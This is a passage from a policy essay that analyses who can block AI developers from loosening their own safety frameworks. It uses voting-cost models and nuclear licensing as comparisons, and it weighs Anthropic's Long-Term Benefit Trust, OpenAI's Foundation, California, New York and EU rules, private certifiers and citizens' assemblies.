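A developer could sort its own amendments in a similar way. In the nine-director example, a company that sent every harmful change to a seven-vote procedure and every harmless one to a five-vote procedure would have an average total cost of 15.1, the same as with the well-aimed protests. Sending all the harmful changes to the five-vote procedure by mistake would add 23.6 to that total, while sending all the harmless ones to the seven-vote procedure would add only 2.0.

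Sorting changes into major and minor is therefore better than requiring seven votes for everything only if fewer than about one in twelve harmful changes gets through as minor. That standard is hard to meet, which is a reason to treat doubtful changes as major. It also matters who does the sorting, because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would probably be sorting his own proposals, while the NRC's staff don't work for the plant.

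The test would need a baseline. A nuclear plant's safety analysis describes particular accidents and calculates their consequences, so engineers can work out whether an amendment makes one of them worse. Developers' risk reports are much less precise. Even with a better baseline, someone would have to decide how large an increase is "significant", and the NRC's regulation doesn't give a number.

A margin of safety is also easier to define for a reactor, where it may be the gap between the highest pressure the operator allows and the pressure at which a pipe bursts. For an AI model, it could be the gap between the model's test scores and the level at which stronger safeguards apply, or between the share of dangerous requests a filter stops and the share it must stop. Both of the AI margins depend on tests that may miss what a model can do.

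Some past changes would be fairly easy to classify. Anthropic's exclusion of more insiders from its security standard would count as major, even if the company's reasons were good. The longer interval between assessments would probably count as major too, since a model can improve a lot in three extra months.

OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework shows why a change must be compared with the old text. If the company compared the new framework only with the new list of dangers, the change would seem to have no effect, because persuasion would no longer be on the list.

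The NRC's questions fit Anthropic's promise to pause poorly, because the promise concerned only later models. They also fit poorly with the July 2026 change to who receives complete Risk Reports, because that change affects who can notice a mistake rather than how dangerous any model is. A test for safety frameworks would need to cover any change that removes a future obligation or makes the company harder to check.

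A company could hold a hearing before loosening a safety rule, as the *Sholly* court wanted, since the old safeguard usually stays in place during the delay. New safeguards could take effect at once. The main exception would be a loosening that the company thinks it needs to respond to a rival. It would then have to show its evidence about the rival to people outside the company, which it might be reluctant to do.

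### Harm without a neighbourhood

Consent rights and hearing rights both rely on distance to identify the people affected. A zoning law can give a say to the owners within 200 feet because a new building mostly affects the people next to it. Reactors can harm people much farther away, so in cases about building or running one, the NRC has generally presumed that anyone living within about 50 miles has enough at stake to take part. For a license amendment, people at that distance usually have to show that the change could plausibly affect them.

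No such line exists for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, because a line wide enough to include everyone affected would include almost everyone, as Goodin concluded. Suppose a protest needs signatures from 20 per cent of a million outsiders, and reaching each signer costs $15. The protest then costs $3 million. If the loosening would do $100 of expected harm to each outsider, or $100 million in all, the protest is worth its cost to the group. But each person can again leave that cost to others, whereas a landowner who can trigger the supermajority alone has a strong reason to act.

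A developer could set a much lower threshold, perhaps a few thousand signatures. Groups that oppose all AI development would then protest every loosening, and rivals might join in to slow the company down. These protests would do little damage in the nine-director example, but they would do more if many of the blocked changes would have made the public safer.

Zoning and nuclear licensing also have the force of law, which safety frameworks lack. A town can't ignore a valid petition, and a reactor's owner can't amend its own licence. Texas had to pass a statute to weaken its protest rule, and the House approved the final text by a recorded vote of 104 to 30. A company that wrote a protest right into its own framework could remove it at a board meeting, unless removing it also counted as a major change. Even then, the company could abandon the whole framework.

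## Trustees, regulators and laws that act for the public

A company can abandon a safety framework it adopted voluntarily, so outsiders may be safer if somebody else shares the decision. That could be a regulator outside the company, or trustees or specially chosen directors inside it. But outsiders can't assume that any of them will protect them better than the company's board does.

### When collective control costs less

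In the fifth chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock compare three ways of organizing an activity. If people act as they please, each person bears whatever harm the others do to him. If they make a voluntary agreement, the burden is mainly the time and effort of bargaining. If the government decides, each person shares the work of reaching decisions and is sometimes outvoted. He should prefer whichever arrangement burdens him least. Harm to outsiders is therefore not enough by itself to justify government control. Most people, for example, would rather put up with looking at a colleague's car than have the government regulate car colours.

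Loosening a safety framework is private action in this sense, even though a board votes on it, because the board doesn't act for the people at risk. A voluntary agreement with millions of them would be impractical to negotiate. That leaves control by the company or by the government, and the drawbacks of government control depend on how the government makes decisions.

Buchanan and Tullock make this point in chapter 14, *The Range and Extent of Collective Action*. They draw the total cost of collective control as a U-shaped curve and the cost of private control as a flat line across it. Collective control costs less than private control only under the decision rules between the two points where the line crosses the curve.

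If leaving the activity in private hands costs each member 60, then in the group of ten voters with the higher bargaining cost, k², collective control costs less when three to seven members must agree. It costs 58 if three or seven must agree and 50 if five must. It costs 68 if only two must agree, because too many decisions go against people, and also if eight must, because bargaining takes too much effort. If private control cost only 45, no voting rule would justify a takeover, but with the lower bargaining cost of k²/4, any rule requiring at least four members to agree would.

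Buchanan and Tullock conclude that debating whether the government should take over an activity is almost meaningless without specifying how the government will decide. They also insist on comparing arrangements that could really exist. A real company board or regulator will always look bad next to a perfect version of the other.

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock expect a majority to overdo whatever it controls, since its members get the benefits without paying the full cost. Voters who want a safeguard might ignore what it costs the company and its customers. Other public choice economists worry more about having too few safeguards. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argues that an industry often obtains regulation and shapes it for its own benefit, which economists call capture. An AI regulator might be slow, and it would be exposed to capture because many of the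 people who understand the technology work for the companies or used to.

The nine-director example shows roughly how much capture or delay would matter. Suppose the directors all vote alike, so requiring a larger majority of them wouldn't help. Suppose also that a regulator must permit every loosening they approve. The regulators' approval rates and costs are invented.

| Regulator | Harmful changes it approves | Harmless changes it approves | Outside cost | Blocked harmless changes | Decision costs | Total |
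|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 30 | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Careful and quick | 20% | 80% | 6 | 2.8 | 7 | **15.8** |
| Careful but slow | 20% | 80% | 6 | 2.8 | 27 | 35.8 |
| Captured | 90% | 95% | 27 | 1.5 | 7 | 35.5 |

A careful, quick regulator halves the total cost. A captured one is slightly worse than no regulator, because its reviews add to the total cost but stop almost nothing. The quick regulator could let through up to about 77 per cent of harmful changes before the company's sole control had a lower total cost.

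A flat ban on loosening would still impose the smallest burden, at 10. But if Anthropic is right that a strict rule can sometimes endanger the public, a regulator who can tell when it does would be more useful than a ban.

A regulator's decisions can also affect people it doesn't answer to. A Californian agency answers to Californians, and people in Kenya have no vote there. Kenyans would still benefit if the agency prevented an epidemic to protect Californians, but nobody in the agency would have to consider a danger that fell only on Kenya.

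### Directors with a duty to outsiders

Anthropic's directors must already consider outsiders' interests as well as profit, because the company is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, they must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

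The directors must therefore consider the outside cost, M × h × p(k) in the formula for T(k), but the duty to balance lets them decide how much weight to give it. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue to enforce the duty, and in a listed company they need 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A person who would be in danger if the company dropped a safeguard can't sue on this ground without owning enough shares.

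The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to make the directors take the duty seriously. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by Anthropic's advisers in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, says the trustees could choose one of the company's five directors at the time, and were later to choose three. *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), in The Tech Portal, reports that the trust could elect four of seven by the time the shares began trading on 19 November 2026.

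### Who the trustees are and what they can stop

Anthropic picked the first trustees, and the trustees choose their successors. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call such people "self-appointed mission guardians". Wicksell's scheme relied on the people voting to resemble those on whose behalf they vote, and the trustees don't meet that condition because the public doesn't elect them.

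Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four trustees who held office in October, when a fifth seat was empty. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. None of them built his reputation in AI safety. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That could matter when the board proposes to redefine a technical threshold, because trustees who can't judge the new definition have to rely on the company's explanation.

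The trustees can't veto a change to the Responsible Scaling Policy, so their power depends on the four directors they elect. If the seven-member board decides by simple majority, a loosening that the other three directors want can pass unless all four of the trust's directors refuse. If the change required five votes, three refusals would be enough to block it, and if it required unanimity, one would be enough.

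Mowshowitz mentions a complication with one of the trust's four seats. If the trust could rely on only three directors, the other four could loosen the policy by themselves.

Trustees can also remove the directors they elected. The board must consult the trust before it amends the policy, so the trustees would hear of a proposal in time to threaten removal. They can't dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but a board majority they chose presumably could.

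In April 2026 the trustees gained the power to ask for outside reviews of Risk Reports. They can learn things from a review that management hasn't told them, though it doesn't add a vote. A review may also sway the company directly, as METR's doubts about the research threshold perhaps did in November.

### What the trustees stand to lose

Anthropic designed the trust to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company, according to its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. This makes them better placed than the founders to judge how much risk outsiders should bear. Each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83, by the figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their holdings, but each would still keep about $4 billion.

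A trustee has little to gain or lose from a harmful loosening of the safety rules. If he allows it, he risks his reputation and bears the same small share of the danger as anyone else. An insurer in his place would lose money, and an elected official could lose office.

Fried and Reiter worry that trustees will be too bold rather than too timid. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they wouldn't renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment followed. Unilever's market value fell by $20 to $26 billion over the next few months, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Unilever then gave the Israeli partner permanent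 rights to the brand, which the directors had tried to prevent, and later spun off its ice cream business.

Fried's remedy is to let investors remove the guardians. In June, before Anthropic listed its shares, a large enough supermajority of its investors could end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. Fried told Gioino that this power makes the arrangement workable, because guardians who know investors can remove them won't go too far. For the public, the same power is a weakness, because the trust can protect outsiders only as far as investors will tolerate. Well before the listing, AI Lab Watch had complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic hadn't shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

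The listing moved much of the power over general shareholder votes from investors to founders. The co-founders jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so four of them can decide. If no majority agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share expires once the number of founders in the arrangement has been below three for 90 days.

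As Mowshowitz reads the filing, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees have a separate class of share that votes on a few matters, and their votes are almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. If he is right, insiders who own a great deal of stock can overrule the public's representatives, although many of these insiders have promised to give much of their stock away.

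Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders leave. *Who controls powerful AI?* (The Standard, 2026) reports that the board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms, which makes it harder to replace all the directors at once.

Until then, the directors will decide on safety questions under heavy financial pressure. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. The company held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It could afford a rule that stopped it from releasing models for a few months, but it might not be able to afford one that stopped it for several years.

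### OpenAI's Foundation and its promises to two states

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its original board had the power that critics of Anthropic's trust would like to see. In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Almost all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the board gave in, and its safety-focused members lost their seats. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but the company couldn't operate without its staff. Anthropic's trustees could face the same threat if they replaced the board to stop a loosening that employees wanted.

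In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation appoints all of the corporation's directors, while Anthropic's trust appoints four of seven. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto safety decisions. On paper, the committee could block a loosening of the safety rules if its veto covers changes to the framework as well as decisions about particular models.

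Nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board, and Fried says that Altman selected that board. If the same people vote on both boards, they will approve on the second whatever they approved on the first. The Foundation also has a financial stake in the company, which KPBS (2025) put at about 26 per cent, a stake then worth $130 billion. A loosening of the safety rules that raised OpenAI's value by 1 per cent would add about $1.3 billion to that stake. The directors couldn't spend this on themselves, but they may find it easy to believe that more money for their charity is good for humanity. When reporters asked OpenAI what would keep the Foundation independent, the company didn't respond.

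OpenAI could not restructure if the attorneys general of California and Delaware objected. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI "on behalf of the People of the State of California". Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set out further commitments in a Statement of No Objection. Voters elect both officials, so this is one of the few times that outsiders who can claim to represent the public have had a say in how OpenAI makes decisions about safety.

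Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, counts 20 concessions in the two documents. It thinks the most important is that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' returns, when they decide on safety and security. This is stricter than the duty of Anthropic's directors, who must balance mission and returns. In the nine-director example, a director would no longer be allowed to treat the company's saving of 20 units as a reason to support a harmful change.

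It is hard to tell whether directors obey such a rule, because they can usually justify a decision on grounds other than profit. A director who wants to relax a safeguard can argue that a weaker OpenAI would leave the field to careless rivals, and the mission allows that argument.

State AG Report adds that only the nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors, and that OpenAI must notify Jennings before making major changes to its governance. Lowering a risk threshold probably doesn't count as a major change. But OpenAI's board can't rewrite these commitments on its own, because they are part of a settlement with the states. Fried wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to relax them before it sells shares to the public. It would then have to persuade two officials it didn't choose, one of whom is suing it over the break-in at Hugging Face.

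| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its members | The trustees themselves | Its own board, which largely overlaps with the company's |
| Directors it chooses | Four of seven | All |
| Can it block a loosening? | Only through the directors it elects | Yes, if its safety committee's veto covers the framework |
| What it loses if it wrongly permits one | Reputation | Reputation, and some of a stake worth $130 billion in 2025 if the harm damages the company |
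| Who can overrule it | Founders with employees, on Mowshowitz's reading | No outside body, though staff forced its predecessor to back down |

*The Enlightened Absolutists* (Free Systems, 2026), an essay by a political economist who has helped design oversight bodies for Meta, argues that a check has to come from outside the company and "have teeth". It compares Anthropic to Frederick the Great, whose tolerance didn't bind his successors. The essay is about the document in which Anthropic tells its model Claude how to behave, but the argument applies just as well to a safety framework that a company writes, interprets and can rewrite.

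As a first step, he proposes an outside board of five to seven people. A board vote or an employee petition could delay any release by 90 days for an independent review. A similar delay for loosening safety rules would have given outsiders three months to read version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy before it took effect. He suggests that a company that fears losing to its rivals could promise to accept the outside board once they do the same.

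### What the law requires when a framework changes

A law could require a developer that changes its safety framework to publish the new text, give reasons for the change, submit to an audit, or obtain permission first. Legislators have so far relied mostly on publication and reasons.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers that train the most computationally demanding models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so the public may learn of a loosening a month after it takes effect. Anthropic's own policy is stricter on this point because it requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

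The most important effect of SB 53 may be that it requires large developers to have a framework, though they can still choose what it promises. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group The Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the law requires companies to adopt a safety plan of their choice and be honest about it, "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it". His group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. The group argued that if OpenAI found the rules unclear, the company should have clarified them before the release.

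The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, so it took in $1 million about every eight minutes. A court might find many violations, and a company would want to avoid the publicity, but the fine alone would hardly influence a vote worth billions. A company that can't keep a promise in its framework can also easily avoid the fine by changing the framework first.

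New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever the developer's framework said. Amendments agreed with the governor dropped that ban and brought the act close to California's, with much the same duties to publish a changed framework and explain the change. A second violation can cost up to $3 million.

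The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further in some respects. It is voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, and signing is a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. A company that updates its framework must log how and why it did so. Within five business days, it must give the unredacted text to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The framework must remain at least state of the art, so a company that weakened its safeguards well below the best current practice would be in breach even if it explained the change honestly. As with liability for falling short of best practices, this requirement gives less protection if all the leading companies loosen their rules together.

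The AI Act also allows much larger fines, up to 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, and 3 per cent of that alone is about $1 billion, a thousand times California's maximum for one violation.

| When a framework changes, must the company... | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
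| publish it? | Yes, within 30 days | Much the same, from 2027 | Full text to the AI Office; a summary to the public where necessary |
| give reasons? | Yes, for material changes | Much the same | Yes, in a log of changes |
| have the change audited? | No | No | No, though outside evaluators must test some models |
| obtain permission? | No | No | No |

All three leave the first judgement about what has changed to the company. Under SB 53, the company must decide whether a change is "material", and Anthropic described its narrower reading of the AI research threshold in April 2026 as mostly a clarification.

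Publication may still protect people if directors dislike defending a bad change in public. Suppose it led the nine like-minded directors to back a harmful loosening 50 per cent of the time instead of 60. The outside cost would fall from 30 to 25, with almost no added burden on anyone. Requiring permission from a careful regulator would cut the outside cost to 6, but would add 5 in decision costs and block some harmless changes. A legislature that isn't confident of getting a careful regulator has a fair reason to begin with publication, though publication would do little to protect people if the directors don't mind criticism.

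### Private certifiers under a state licence

Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a middle course between self-regulation and regulation by a government agency. The state would license private organizations to set safety standards and certify the developers that meet them. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The state could revoke the licence of a certifier that did its job badly.

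A private certifier could answer the complaint that regulators are slow, because it can hire quickly and rewrite its standards without waiting for a legislature. It could also have a say in whether a developer loosens its safety rules. If a developer's certificate depended on its safety framework, the developer would have to get the certifier's approval for any serious change or lose its legal protection.

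But developers would pay the certifiers and could choose among them. A strict certifier might then lose its customers to a lenient one, and the people at risk would have no say in which one is chosen. The threat of losing a licence deters leniency only if the state can tell which certifiers are too lenient, and a state that could do that might be able to regulate the developers itself. The legal protection also removes some of the developer's reason to be careful, so the public is worse off if the certificate turns out to be poor evidence of safety.

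In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether it matters who pays an inspector. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories responded by polluting less.

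The result suggests that certification can work if the company neither chooses nor pays the certifier, an arrangement Ball does not propose. But it may overstate how well certification would work for AI. Anyone with the right instrument can check a chimney reading, and repeated measurements kept the Gujarat auditors honest. A lenient AI certifier would be harder to catch, because two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

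### Citizens' assemblies

Trustees, attorneys general and certifiers decide what the public would want without asking it, whereas a citizens' assembly asks a small part of the public. The organizers choose members by lot, usually so that the group resembles the population in age, sex and region. The members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the question over several weekends and vote on recommendations.

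Consulting a randomly chosen panel avoids much of the time and expense of consulting millions of people. Suppose that 70 per cent of the public would reject a loosening after thinking it over. A majority of a panel of 101 would then almost certainly reject it too. If only 55 per cent of the public would reject it, the panel would still do so about 84 per cent of the time. Panel members also have a stronger reason to study the question than ordinary voters do, because each has one vote in 101 instead of one in a million.

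The best-known success is Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair, which considered the country's constitutional ban on most abortions. Of the members who voted, 64 per cent recommended allowing abortion for any reason. In a referendum in May 2018, 66 per cent of voters chose to remove the ban. The assembly seems to have judged the public's views well on a question that politicians had avoided for years.

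In British Columbia, an assembly of 160 citizens spent most of 2004 studying the province's voting system and recommended a new one by 146 votes to 7. The government had said in advance that the change would need 60 per cent in a referendum. The proposal got 57.7 per cent, so the old system stayed. The assembly could inform voters, but the outcome still depended on the 60 per cent threshold.

When politicians keep the final say, they can reject an assembly's advice, as happened with France's assembly on climate policy. Its 150 members made 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on unfiltered, but he immediately rejected three, and his government later weakened or dropped many others. A company's board would have even less reason to follow an assembly's unwelcome advice, because the assembly's members couldn't vote against the directors at the next election.

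In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to ask about 1,000 Americans which principles an AI model should follow, and then trained an experimental model on the answers. About half of the public's principles matched the company's own. The participants voted online without meeting to deliberate, and they advised on how a chatbot should behave, not on how much danger the public should accept. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can consult ordinary people about a technical product at modest cost.

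An assembly considering whether to loosen a safety framework would need to see evidence that companies now redact. Its members could sign confidentiality agreements, as jurors and trustees do elsewhere, but the public would then have to trust them much as it trusts the trustees. The members would at least own no shares in the company, and the company wouldn't have picked them.

### How each arrangement affects a loosening

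Some of these arrangements can add a vote against loosening the safety rules, while others keep directors better informed or make a bad decision more expensive. The rest only let outsiders find out what the company has decided.

| Arrangement | Main effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust elects four of seven directors | Changes the vote | All four may have to refuse, and insiders may be able to overrule the trust |
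| Trust's approval of Risk Reports that rely on marginal risk | Changes the vote | Covers decisions under the policy, not amendments to it |
| Outside reviews at the trust's request | Changes what deciders know | Trustees have to ask for them |
| OpenAI safety committee's veto | Changes the vote | Its members come from an overlapping group of directors |
| OpenAI directors' duty to ignore stockholders' returns on safety | Changes what deciders may weigh | Nobody can easily check their reasons |
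| California's and New York's duty to publish and justify changes | Only informs outsiders | News may come a month after the change |
| California's and New York's fines for breaking a framework | Changes what deciders pay | Small, and a company can loosen the framework first |
| EU Code of Practice, with fines under the AI Act | Changes what deciders pay | The standard may fall if all companies loosen together |
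| Licensed private certifiers | Changes what deciders pay, and the vote if the certificate depends on the framework | Developers choose and pay the certifier, or opt out |
| Citizens' assembly that advises | Changes what deciders know | The board can ignore it |
| Regulator or assembly whose permission the company needs | Changes the vote | Capture or delay; none of the three sets of rules requires it |
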